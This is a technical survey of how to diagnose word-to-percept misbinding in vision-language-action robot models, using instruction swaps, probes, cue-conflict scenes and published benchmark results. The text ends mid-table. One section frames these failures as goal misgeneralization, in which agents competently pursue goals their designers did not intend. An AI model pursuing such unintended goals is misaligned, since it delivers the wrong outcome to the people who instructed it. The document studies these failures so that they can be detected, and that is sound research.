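# Diagnosing word-to-percept misbinding in embodied agents with probes, instruction swaps and discrimination tests

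## The failure and its rival explanations

A language-conditioned agent is a robot or simulated character that acts on instructions in ordinary words. Told to "pick up the red block", a robot that views the table through cameras may lift a block cleanly but choose the wrong one. Repairing the agent requires knowing the cause, which can't be identified from the error alone. The agent may not see the difference between the blocks, the instruction may have no influence on the movement, or training may have attached the word "red" to something other than the colour. This last fault is word-to-percept misbinding, in which a word in the instruction consistently steers the agent to the wrong perceived feature, object or place, although the agent perceives the right one.

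### From words to movement

Many current agents of this kind are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes a VLA as a vision-language model "with actions attached". The vision-language model, which engineers call the backbone, has already learned from images and text on the web which words go with which pictures. Developers then train it further on recordings of a robot doing a task, often with a person at the controls. Each recording comes with a sentence that describes the task, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded movements.

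*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the design that almost every current VLA follows. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens, each a list of numbers representing one patch of the image. The backbone, which has 2 to 7 billion parameters in open models, processes these with the instruction's tokens. An action module turns the result into a short sequence of movements, and the cycle repeats with a new image. Some VLAs, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, output movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Newer ones, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, add a smaller network called the action expert, which refines random noise into a continuous movement in a few steps.

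Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that neither π0.5 nor GR00T N1.7 has a separate module for grounding, the linking of words to the things they refer to. The action expert receives the scene only through the backbone, so any link between "red" and the red block must be learned from the training data. If more than one link fits the data, the network may learn any of them.

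### A red cube and a blue cylinder

A hypothetical robot arm was trained on blocks of several colours and shapes, but every block that the demonstrators called "red" was also a cylinder. At test, the arm faces a red cube, a blue cylinder and a green ball. It is told to "pick up the red block", and it picks up the blue cylinder. The red cube is the instructed target, the object that the instruction's author means, and the cylinder and the ball are its rivals.

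The training data did not rule this out, because an agent for which "red" means "cylinder" would have reproduced every demonstration as well as one for which it means the colour. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap using conditional entropy, H(T | x), which measures how much uncertainty about the task T remains once x is known. In the demonstrations for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, this uncertainty is close to zero given the instruction alone, and in three of the four task groups it is also close to zero given the scene alone. A network can therefore fit the data using one input without learning to combine the two.

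### Six explanations

At least six explanations fit the blue cylinder failure, and three kinds of test provide evidence about them. An instruction swap changes only the instruction, keeping the scene and the robot's starting position fixed. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An attribute probe predicts what an object looks like, a word probe predicts what the instruction says, and a target-position probe predicts where the instructed target is, which requires information from both the instruction and the image. A discrimination test uses the agent's behaviour to check whether it can act on the difference between two objects.

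Perhaps the agent cannot perceive the colour. Similar failures do occur. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that their maze-playing agents received images shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, which made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time. This explanation is less likely for colour in VLAs. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, had VLAs answer two-way questions by moving a cube onto one of two pictures. The models scored between 82% and 91% on colour, where guessing would score 50%, though π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored only 49% on shape. If the arm in the example cannot perceive colour, changing "red" to "green" in the instruction will not reliably redirect it, an attribute probe will fail to recover the cube's colour, and the arm will fail any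 discrimination test between objects that differ only in colour.

A second possibility is a scene default, an object or movement that the agent goes for in a given scene regardless of the instruction. If most demonstrations at this table ended with a cylinder in the gripper, the agent may reach for the cylinder whenever it sees the table. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents such defaults in several VLAs. With the instruction removed altogether, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of LIBERO tasks. When the instruction called for an unfamiliar task in a familiar scene, π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the old task in 65.6%. In one group of tasks, removing the old object raised the share of trials with contact on the right one from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over three models. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that carried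 out nearly the same motion when the instruction was a string such as "xxx".

If a scene default explains the failure, the arm should take the blue cylinder after every instruction swap. The probes can still all succeed. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) recovered the newly named object almost perfectly from the activations of models that mostly kept fetching the old one. The arm should also pass a discrimination test, as long as the test scenes do not trigger the same default.

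Training may instead have tied "red" to shape, so that the word consistently sends the arm to cylinders. Swapping in "green" would then redirect the arm to the ball, which would not happen if the arm were following a scene default, and "red" would bring it back to the cylinder. An attribute probe would recover the cube's red color. The arm would also pass a discrimination test between a red and a blue cube, as long as something other than the word "red" told it which one to take. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report a similar case without words in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and later usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

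Training may instead have tied the word to a place. Suppose the demonstrators tended to put the red cylinder on the left, where the blue cylinder now stands. "Red" would send the arm left regardless of which object was there, and swapping the word to "green" would send it to where green objects used to stand. The attribute probe and the discrimination test would give the same results as if the word were tied to shape, since the agent perceives the cube's colour in both cases. An experimenter has to move the objects to distinguish the two explanations.

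In the nearest published case, Chen and colleagues swapped the positions of objects without changing the instruction, and π0.5 often went to the familiar position. When they shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. In all nine trials that combined the swap with the shift, the arm tracked the displaced object in the familiar position instead of the object named in the instruction. So the model used vision to guide the arm but not to choose the object. Nine trials are few, however, and a scene default could also produce this result. It is harder to explain other trials that way. In about 15% of 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions, the arm performed a different task from training, and many of these trials used a shared scene where only the wording could have caused the switch. Even there, the whole instruction steered the arm, and the experiment does not isolate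 the effect of a single word.

The agent may also never have learned the word "red", perhaps because demonstrators used it too rarely or the scene always made it unnecessary. "Red" would then have no more effect than a nonsense word, and other influences, such as a scene default, would determine the agent's choice. Replacing "red" with an invented word tests this explanation. If the agent's behavior stays the same, while "green" and "ball" still redirect the arm, the problem is specific to "red". Under this explanation, the attribute probe and the discrimination test should succeed. A word probe may well succeed too, because the tokens for "red" and "blue" differ at the input whether or not any later layer uses them. A target-position probe should fail for instructions with "red".

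Web training makes this explanation unlikely for a VLA and a word as common as "red". It is more plausible for product names, or for agents that learned language only from their own tasks. Sensitivity also varies by the kind of word. Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted comparatively little when the instruction named an object absent from the scene, but strongly when it replaced "left" with "right". The study measured whether the wording affected the predicted movement, not whether the model interpreted it correctly.

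Finally, the arm may aim correctly but fail in execution, for example by reaching for the red cube, knocking it aside and closing on the cylinder next to it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, scored aim, grasp and completion separately over 50 simulated tasks. A fine-tuned π0 approached the correct object in 84.5% of trials on average, grasped it in 54.4% and finished the task in 30.4%. If execution is the problem, every instruction swap should redirect the approach, all the probes should succeed, and the arm should pass a discrimination test scored by where it headed rather than what it lifted. However, the study's measure of aim counts an approach as correct if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment, so in a crowded scene an arm that merely passes over the red cube on its way to the cylinder would also count.

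Of the six, only the cases where the word is tied to shape or to place are misbinding. Both require that the word has a consistent effect and that the agent perceives the cube's colour, and a diagnosis has to establish each separately.

### Goal or capability

AI safety research has an older way of sorting such failures. Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, in situations unlike their training. In a capability generalization failure (also called "capability misgeneralization"), the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Their best-known agent learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring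 the coin.

They also formalised the distinction. For a path τ that an agent follows, p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ if the agent is maximising some reward, averaged over many candidate rewards. p_dev(τ) is the probability of τ if the agent follows some fixed rule with no goal behind it, averaged over many such rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and a 0.07 probability for one that got stuck.

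Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system and added the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally define an agent as capable if developers could tune it to do the task well much faster than they could train one from scratch. One of their examples shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the image was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and was penalised repeatedly.

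A misread word does not fit neatly into either goal misgeneralization or capability failure. Judged by its movements, the arm with the blue cylinder is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, since it approaches, grasps and lifts without a fault. But if its goal is described as "fetch whatever the instruction names", the goal is intact and the arm simply doesn't know what "red" means, which is a lack of capability. Langosco and colleagues roughly match capabilities to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward. The meaning of "red" in an instruction belongs to both, because it is a fact about how people label blocks and it also determines which block counts as success. They also describe the CoinRun agent's failure in terms of perception, writing that it "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. They add that the two kinds of failure are hard to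 disentangle in supervised learning, and VLAs are usually trained to imitate demonstrations, which is supervised learning.

The extra condition from Shah and colleagues helps somewhat. If a few demonstrations with red cubes fix the arm's behaviour, it already had the capability, and the failure counts as one of goals. If the vision encoder discards colour, quick tuning of the action module will not help, and the failure counts as one of capability. But "quickly" has no fixed threshold, and their definition deliberately makes no claim about an internal goal, so it cannot distinguish an arm with the goal of reaching cylinders from one that binds "red" to the wrong percept. The same overlap between goals and capability arises in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where agents propose their own targets and need capability to judge whether a target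 is reachable.

The choice of label still has practical consequences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that improvements that normally help an agent generalize can do harm when its goal is wrong, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently. Better motor control would fix an arm that fumbles the red cube, but it would make an arm with a misbound word deliver blue cylinders more reliably. In this respect misbinding belongs with the goal failures, however one judges the competence behind it.

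### Why a success rate cannot decide

In the example's single trial, all six explanations would produce the same result, a failure. Kachaev and colleagues split success into perception, knowledge, control and environment, and note that a given success rate can come from strong knowledge with weak control or from weak knowledge with well-practised movements. A high success rate doesn't rule out misbinding either. An arm for which "red" means "cylinder" would be right every time in scenes where the red block is the only cylinder. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of trials on one group of LIBERO tasks with the original instructions. When the instruction named a different object in the same scenes, it went for that object in 13.0% of trials and for the original one in 86.5%.

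Recording which object the arm chose and the path it took is more informative than recording only success. A path that runs straight to the cylinder is evidence against a fumbled grasp at the cube. But the blue cylinder is also the only cylinder on the table, it may stand where red blocks used to stand, and the arm may take it from this table under any instruction. Repeating the same trial, even a thousand times, would not distinguish these three explanations.

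## Building scenes that separate the possible meanings of a word

Rearranging the table can separate some of the explanations for the blue cylinder. After the cylinder moves to the right and the green ball takes its place on the left, "red" should send the arm to the cylinder if training tied the word to shape, and to the ball if training tied it to the left-hand side. This is called a cue-conflict design because it gives each cue a different object. A cue is a perceivable feature, such as colour, shape or place, that a word could have become tied to in training.

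The experimenter first lists the cues that accompanied the word in training, then builds scenes in which each cue belongs to a different object and counterbalances the objects' positions. Before any trial counts, the experimenter checks that the agent can reach every object and see it at the agent's own image resolution. Finally, the experimenter repeats the test on agents trained from different random seeds.

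### Listing the cues

To list the possible meanings of "red", the experimenter starts with the training data. For every demonstration whose instruction contains the word, the experimenter records what the target looked like, where it stood, what stood around it and where the camera was. Any property that most of these targets share is a possible meaning.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) measure how closely two such factors go together in a dataset. They use normalised mutual information, Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)), where I(u, v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other and H is the uncertainty about each factor alone. The measure is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. In one of their real-robot tests, π0 learned one instruction from one camera viewpoint and a second from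 another, so either factor identified the other. When given the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the arm carried out the first instruction.

An average over the whole dataset can hide a problem with a single word. Suppose a quarter of the arm's demonstrations said "red", always with a cylinder, and a third of the other demonstrations also used cylinders. The normalised mutual information between "the instruction says red" and "the target is a cylinder" is then only about 0.34, even though every red target was a cylinder. So it helps to compute, for each word, the share of its targets that had each property.

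Some cues belong to the whole scene rather than to any one object, such as the camera viewpoint, the background or the arrangement of the other objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares two groups of LIBERO tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, each target has its own arrangement of distractors, so the layout also identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, followed the instruction in LIBERO-Goal but ignored it in LIBERO-Object. Such cues produce scene defaults, and no object in a test scene can represent them, so the experimenter has to hold them constant within a comparison and then repeat the comparison in other scenes.

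### Giving each cue its own object

In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of the design that is still a good example to follow. They adapted it from a 1988 experiment in which infants tended to assume that a new word referred to an object's shape rather than its colour, size or texture.

Their agent moved through a simulated room with two rotating objects at the far end. At each step it received an 84-by-84-pixel image and a one-word instruction, and it chose one of eight movements, such as stepping forward or looking left. It earned a reward for bumping into the object that matched the word and a penalty for bumping into the other. The network started from random weights, so it could learn what words meant only from these rewards and penalties.

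The researchers taught the agent colour words, whose targets could have any shape, and shape words, whose targets could have any colour, so the meaning of each word was clear. They also taught it nonsense words such as "dax", whose target was always a black pencil. No other object in training was black or a pencil, so "dax" could mean "black", "pencil" or the combination, and the agent would have earned the same reward with any of these meanings.

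In the test episodes, the agent received the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. The pencil's shape and the fork's colour had gone with "dax" in training, while blue things and forks were new to the agent. Neither object had a feature that the agent already knew by another name. Otherwise, an agent might avoid a red pencil because it had learned to go to red things when it heard "red". The researchers switched learning off during the tests, since the tests would otherwise have taught the agent what "dax" meant. They ran 1,000 random test episodes at a time, counting +10 for a choice by shape and −10 for a choice by colour.

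An agent that learned 8 colour words and no shape words developed a strong colour bias, as one would expect. An agent that learned 8 colour words and 8 shape words also developed a colour bias. Of the three training regimes compared, only learning 20 shape words and no colour words led an agent to choose clearly by shape.

The balanced regime is the most informative for test design. Colour and pencil shape had accompanied "dax" equally often, and the agent had practised colour words and shape words equally, yet it tied "dax" to colour. Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because colour is directly available in the pixel values, whereas the network has to learn to extract shape. Experimenters have to test which cue an agent has tied to a word, because counting how often each cue accompanied the word does not predict it.

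The regime that produced a shape bias removed the colour words and also raised the number of shape words from 8 to 20. The study does not report an agent trained on only the 8 shape words, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the bias. The results also come from the best 5 of 16 training runs with varied settings, so they describe agents that learned well.

The study measured a preference, not an error, because "dax" had no correct meaning. "Red" has one, so the same design shows whether the agent uses the cue that the instruction's author intended. The red cube replaces the black fork, and the blue cylinder replaces the blue pencil. Adding a third object with neither cue, such as the green ball, helps distinguish random choice from a weak preference. The two look the same when there are only two objects, but with three, an agent that chooses at random will take the ball about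 a third of the time.

One pair of objects is not enough, because the apparent strength of a preference can vary a great deal with the objects chosen. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier with sets of three photographs: an object, a second object of the same shape in another colour, and a third of the same colour in another shape. The network favoured shape in both collections it was tested on, matching by shape in 68% of cases on a psychology laboratory's collection, which controlled for object size and background, and in 97% of cases on a collection of web photographs with white backgrounds. The second collection contained 30 triples and took one person about two days to assemble, so varying the objects need not take long.

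Ritter and colleagues found a shape bias in their classifier, whereas Hill and colleagues found a colour bias. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because the classifier had learned from ImageNet, a photograph collection with many more categories based on shape than on colour. If they are right, a robot whose instructions mostly name kinds of object, such as mugs and bowls, may be more likely to tie a rare colour word to shape.

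### Counterbalancing the positions

An agent can also tie a word to a position. Every object has a position, so a scene can't set aside one object to represent that cue, as it can for colour or shape. The usual solution is to run every arrangement equally often, which means six arrangements for three objects in three positions. The table shows which object the arm would be expected to pick up after "pick up the red block" if training tied "red" to the colour, to cylinders or to the left-hand position.

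| Left | Centre | Right | Tied to colour | Tied to cylinders | Tied to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | red cube | cylinder | cube | cylinder | ball |
| ball | cylinder | red cube | cube | cylinder | ball |
| red cube | ball | cylinder | cube | cylinder | cube |
| red cube | cylinder | ball | cube | cylinder | cube |
| cylinder | ball | red cube | cube | cylinder | cylinder |
| cylinder | red cube | ball | cube | cylinder | cylinder |

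Only the first two arrangements separate all three meanings at once. The other four help distinguish a mechanical bias from a misbound word. If the experimenter used only one arrangement, with the cylinder on the right, an arm that favours the right for mechanical reasons would look like one that ties "red" to cylinders. An arm that follows place takes each object twice over all six arrangements, which looks like random choice until someone sorts the trials by position. The experimenter therefore needs to record both the object taken and its position in each trial.

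Counterbalancing also allows a stricter comparison between pairs of scenes. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, compared the first movements of twelve trained models when the layout of coloured blocks changed but the requested block stayed in the same place. An arm that aims at the named block should start the same way both times. Only LingBot-VA did, with first movements that differed by 0.039 radians, the same as between repeats of an identical trial. For π0.5 the difference was 0.092 radians, compared with 0.053 between repeats and 0.160 for a change of layout. In the other models, the first movement mostly followed the layout. Yet changing the colour word altered the first movement in nine of the twelve models, by about three times the variation between repeats or more, so a model can respond to a colour word without aiming at the block it names.

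### Words tied to places

Robots trained on demonstrations are especially likely to associate an object's name with a place, because demonstrators often put the same object in the same spot. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) uses the term "spatial overfitting" for when a robot, given an object's name, moves its arm to where that object stood in the demonstrations.

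To study what π0 computes from its instructions, Li averaged the activations at the instruction's tokens over 20 demonstrations of each task and called the result a "text latent". When the instruction was blank, adding this average back into the network raised success on LIBERO-Object from 28% to 94%, so the average contained most of what the model needed to select a task. Li then rearranged a scene so that a carton of orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the wine bottle stood nearby, where the cream cheese had been. Given the text latent and the wording for picking up the wine bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old place and took the orange juice. Across four such tasks, Li got π0 to fetch and deliver the substituted object in 85% of trials.

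A second experiment tested four VLAs on LIBERO-Object, where the target is in the centre in five tasks and in the top right corner in the other five. Li changed the instruction to "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every corner target. The models still put the original targets in the basket in 86% to 99% of trials, even when the cream cheese or the soup was elsewhere in the scene. When Li moved the targets to a third location, all four models failed every time, because the arm went to the old location and picked up whatever was there.

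This second experiment does not establish that the names were responsible. Each scene in LIBERO-Object has its own layout, so a model that ignored its instruction and followed a scene default would do just as well with two instructions as with ten. The orange juice test is stronger evidence because its scene comes from LIBERO-Goal. The ten tasks there share one layout, so the model has to use the instruction to choose the place.

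Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two explanations for six VLAs. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models closed it at the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. As with Li's two instructions, either explanation fits, because the arm had also picked up its target at that location in every demonstration of that scene. They therefore built a second comparison, which kept the scene as it was in training but used an instruction that named a different object in it. That object had stood elsewhere in the demonstrations of its own task, so the scene's usual target location, the named object's training location and its current location were all different.

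| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual target place | Named object's training place | Named object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

In the first three models, the scene mostly determined the destination, whatever the instruction. In π0, its variant π0-FAST and π0.5, the instruction determined the destination, but that destination was a memorized location. This supports Li's account of π0 but counts against extending it to OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 99% in Li's experiment with two instructions, probably by ignoring them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites Li's finding and adds evidence from inside the networks, where injecting activations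 from another task sends the arm to recorded coordinates.

When a test moves an object, it is safer to put it in a location that no task used. In the exchange test by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 closed its gripper on the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In 14 of those 42, the object was in a spot where the targets of other tasks stood in training, so the arm may have been repeating a trained movement. Zhang and colleagues left these episodes out of their stricter count.

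How far the targets move also matters. In another set of scenes, the training places were empty and the targets had moved by different amounts. π0.5 reached all targets that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres and 24% of those that had moved further. For π0-FAST, the figures were 80%, 50% and 3%. An arm that goes to a remembered place can still correct its path towards something it sees nearby, as in the 10-centimetre shifts that Chen and colleagues tried. Small shifts therefore make a word tied to a place look as if it is tied to an object.

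Experimenters can also make location a weaker cue during training and test whether the agent still relies on it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

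Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, built a similar ladder for VLAs. A simulated arm had to grasp one of five objects, including an apple, a mug and a Rubik's cube. On the lowest rung, each object appeared within its own 4 by 6 centimetre region, about as much variation as LIBERO has. The next two rungs enlarged the regions to 8 by 12 and 12 by 16 centimetres, and the top rung scattered the objects over the whole 35 by 50 centimetre workspace. The researchers trained separate models for each rung. SmolVLA, a small VLA with 0.45 billion parameters, grasped the named object in 90% of trials on the lowest rung, 37% and 41% on the next two, and 2% on the top rung.

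Emukpere and colleagues interpret the collapse under full randomization as a failure to select the target, but their own control makes this less certain. With a single object on the table, and so nothing to select, SmolVLA grasped it in 15% of trials under the same randomization. The drop from 15% to 2% may be due to selection, but most of the fall from 90% has to do with the difficulty of grasping an object that could be anywhere.

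Their other experiment avoids this problem. It kept the small regions but let each object appear in three of the five regions during training, reserving the remaining two for the test. The model had seen every object and every region, so the test was no harder for the arm. On familiar pairings, SmolVLA ended within 5 centimetres of the named object in every trial and grasped it in 44%. On new pairings, it ended near the object in 2% and never held it at the end, though it still grasped something in 31%. This comparison is more useful than the ladder for diagnosing a word because it breaks the link between name and place and changes little else. Recording where the arm went instead would make it more useful still. If the arm headed for one of the object's three familiar regions, the model has tied the name to places, but if it went anywhere, the model may have had no particular target.

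### Checking that the agent can see and reach everything

Objects that are plain to the person who built a test scene can be hard for the agent to make out if it receives a much smaller image. This can affect a cue-conflict test, as in the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned the colour and not the shape.

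Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined this result and looked at the images the agent received. The shrinking hid the line about half the time but hid the gem only about a fifth of the time. In the largest mazes, a whole square became a patch two or three pixels across, and the thin line could fall between pixels. The gem was also a slightly different shade of yellow from the line.

The unequal visibility favours the gem. If the two objects disappear independently, both are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in another 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference that went to whichever object it could see would take the gem 65% of the time. This is well short of 89%, so visibility alone probably doesn't explain the result. But in a test of a weaker preference, it would be misleading to assume that an agent with no preference takes the gem 50% of the time.

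Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the test by redrawing both objects in pure colours and using only 5-by-5 mazes, in which the objects were always visible. They also removed the dead ends. In the original mazes, the only route to one object sometimes led through the other, and Langosco and colleagues had to exclude trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Agents could still touch an object by accident, so the researchers measured how often this happened by placing an invisible object in the maze. Agents heading for the yellow line stepped on it about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% for one object counts as a full preference. The first agent they trained in the new mazes still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

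The same checks apply to a robot. The experimenter should save the images exactly as the network receives them, after any cropping and shrinking, and count the pixels that each object covers in every arrangement. The two scenes being compared also have to look different in the camera image. Chen and colleagues found this when they trained on extra scenes that mirrored the originals front to back. The mirrored scenes required different movements, but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

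The experimenter can check reach by putting each object alone in each position and asking for it by name. If the arm can't pick up a lone red cube on the right, its failure to choose the cube there is weak evidence of a problem with the word "red". Emukpere and colleagues ran their single-object control for this purpose. If they had reported only the 2% success rate with five objects, a reader could have blamed all the failures on language.

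### Repeating over training seeds

A random seed is the number that determines a network's initial weights and other random parts of training. Agents that differ only in their seeds can perform equally well in training and still rely on different cues. Ritter and colleagues found this in image classifiers, whose shape bias varied greatly in strength between seeds even though their accuracy was nearly the same.

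Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the random seed, and tested each agent in 1,000 mazes. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original result, but several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because green is no closer to yellow than red is.

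The proposed explanation is that the agent receives colour as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a high value in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid or both, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. An agent that relies on the green grid will find a green line but may not detect a red one. If it relies on the red grid instead, it will go to the yellow gem when the alternative is a green line.

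Tests on plain black backgrounds, where a red line does not appear in the green grid, support this account in part. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for the green line over the red one also predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. The researchers trained another 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one grid, and expected them to learn the shape. These agents also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which does not fit the account.

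These agents had no language, so the study provides no direct evidence about words, but it shows a risk in choosing which cues to test. "Colour" and "shape" are the experimenter's categories, and the agent may rely on something narrower that coincides with one of them in the chosen scene. Had the researchers tested only the red line, they would have concluded that the agents go by colour. The remedy is to vary the values within each cue, for example by testing "red" with an orange, a pink and a dark red cube, and with competing objects in more than one colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that pure colours are rare in real images, so a VLA is less likely to depend on a single colour grid.

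The number of seeds needed depends on how rare the alternative is. If one training run in five ties the word to a different cue, the chance of seeing no such run is about 51% with three runs (0.8³) and 11% with ten. Some alternatives are much rarer. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that moved skilfully and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

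Diagnosing one robot doesn't require training its model repeatedly, because the question is what "red" does in the network that the robot runs. A claim about the training data, for instance that demonstrations with only red cylinders cause "red" to mean "cylinder", requires training the model with several random seeds. Few laboratories can train a large VLA ten times, but retraining only the final stage on the robot's own demonstrations takes less compute and tests part of the claim. Every copy then shares the effects of the earlier training.

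## Swapping the instruction while the scene stays fixed

Once each cue has its own object, the experimenter can change the instruction. If the arm's behaviour differs more between instructions than between repeats of the same trial, the change in wording caused the difference.

### Measuring a swap

Let s be the scene, w the original instruction, w′ its replacement and t(w) the object that w names. P(c | w, s) is the probability that the agent goes for object c given instruction w in scene s. The redirection rate is P(t(w′) | w′, s), the share of swapped trials in which the agent goes for the newly named target. In most published tests, the model learned the original instruction in the same scene, so the old target is also the most likely scene default, meaning the object the agent goes for regardless of the instruction. Studies therefore also tend to report P(t(w) | w′, s), the share of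 swapped trials in which the agent still goes for the old target.

Models such as π0.5 build each movement from random noise, so their choices can vary between identical trials, and every instruction needs many trials. On a physical robot, it is safer to run the instructions in random order, because a camera that slips partway through testing could otherwise affect one instruction more than another. The layouts also need to vary. In their largest prompt tests, Grant and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task from a single starting state, which measures behavior in one layout precisely but provides little evidence about others.

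If K instructions name K different objects in one scene, an agent that ignores the words cannot average more than 1/K accuracy across them. Its choice probabilities are the same under every instruction and add up to at most 1. With three blocks on the table, an average clearly above a third therefore means that the words affect the agent's choice. An agent that uses the words can still score below a third if it has misbound several of them.

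### Naming another object or attribute

The most informative replacement instruction names another object that the agent can see and reach, because a correct response is then possible and differs from the original one. "Pick up the ball" should send the arm to the green ball. If it does, something in the sentence influenced the choice, but several words changed at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

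A narrower test changes a single attribute word, such as "red" to "green", so that any change in the arm's choice is due to that word. If the arm fetches the ball for "green" but the cylinder for "red", the agent can use at least one colour word and the fault probably lies with "red". Swapping in "blue" would reveal less in this scene, because an arm with a scene default would take the blue cylinder anyway.

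The experimenter also has to check where the newly named object stood in training. The ten LIBERO-Object targets shared two places, five in each. If the old and new targets shared a place, an arm that ties names to places will pick up the old one, as would an arm that follows a scene default, so the swap can't distinguish them. Four of the nine possible replacements for each target have this problem.

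Shared training places may explain part of a disagreement about π0.5. When the instruction named another object in a LIBERO-Object scene, Jiang and colleagues saw the arm go for the old target in 86.5% of trials. Zhang and colleagues used only pairs of objects with different training places, and saw the arm close its gripper at the old target in 18%. Shared places affect fewer than half of the possible swaps, so they cannot explain the whole gap. The two studies also used different fine-tuned copies of the model and different measures (a "committed approach" versus a closed gripper), which could explain more of it.

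### Approach, contact and completion

"Goes for" can mean that the arm heads towards an object, touches it or finishes the task with it. The three measures can give quite different pictures of the same trials, as the results from LIBERO-CF show. Fang and colleagues built this benchmark by giving new but feasible instructions in LIBERO's familiar scenes. It has four groups of tasks:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in training.
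- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has several steps and involves new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

The researchers ran 50 trials per task. Their "grounding rate" is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the named object, whether or not it finishes the task. They computed the same two figures for the task the model had learned in that scene. Each table cell gives the percentage for the instructed task, followed by the percentage for the training task.

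| Model | Measure | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Contact | 6.8 / 84.7 | 2.0 / 99.6 | 4.0 / 62.9 | 6.0 / 87.3 | 4.7 / 83.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Completion | 1.1 / 80.7 | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.2 / 54.4 | 0.1 / 81.7 | 0.4 / 78.6 |
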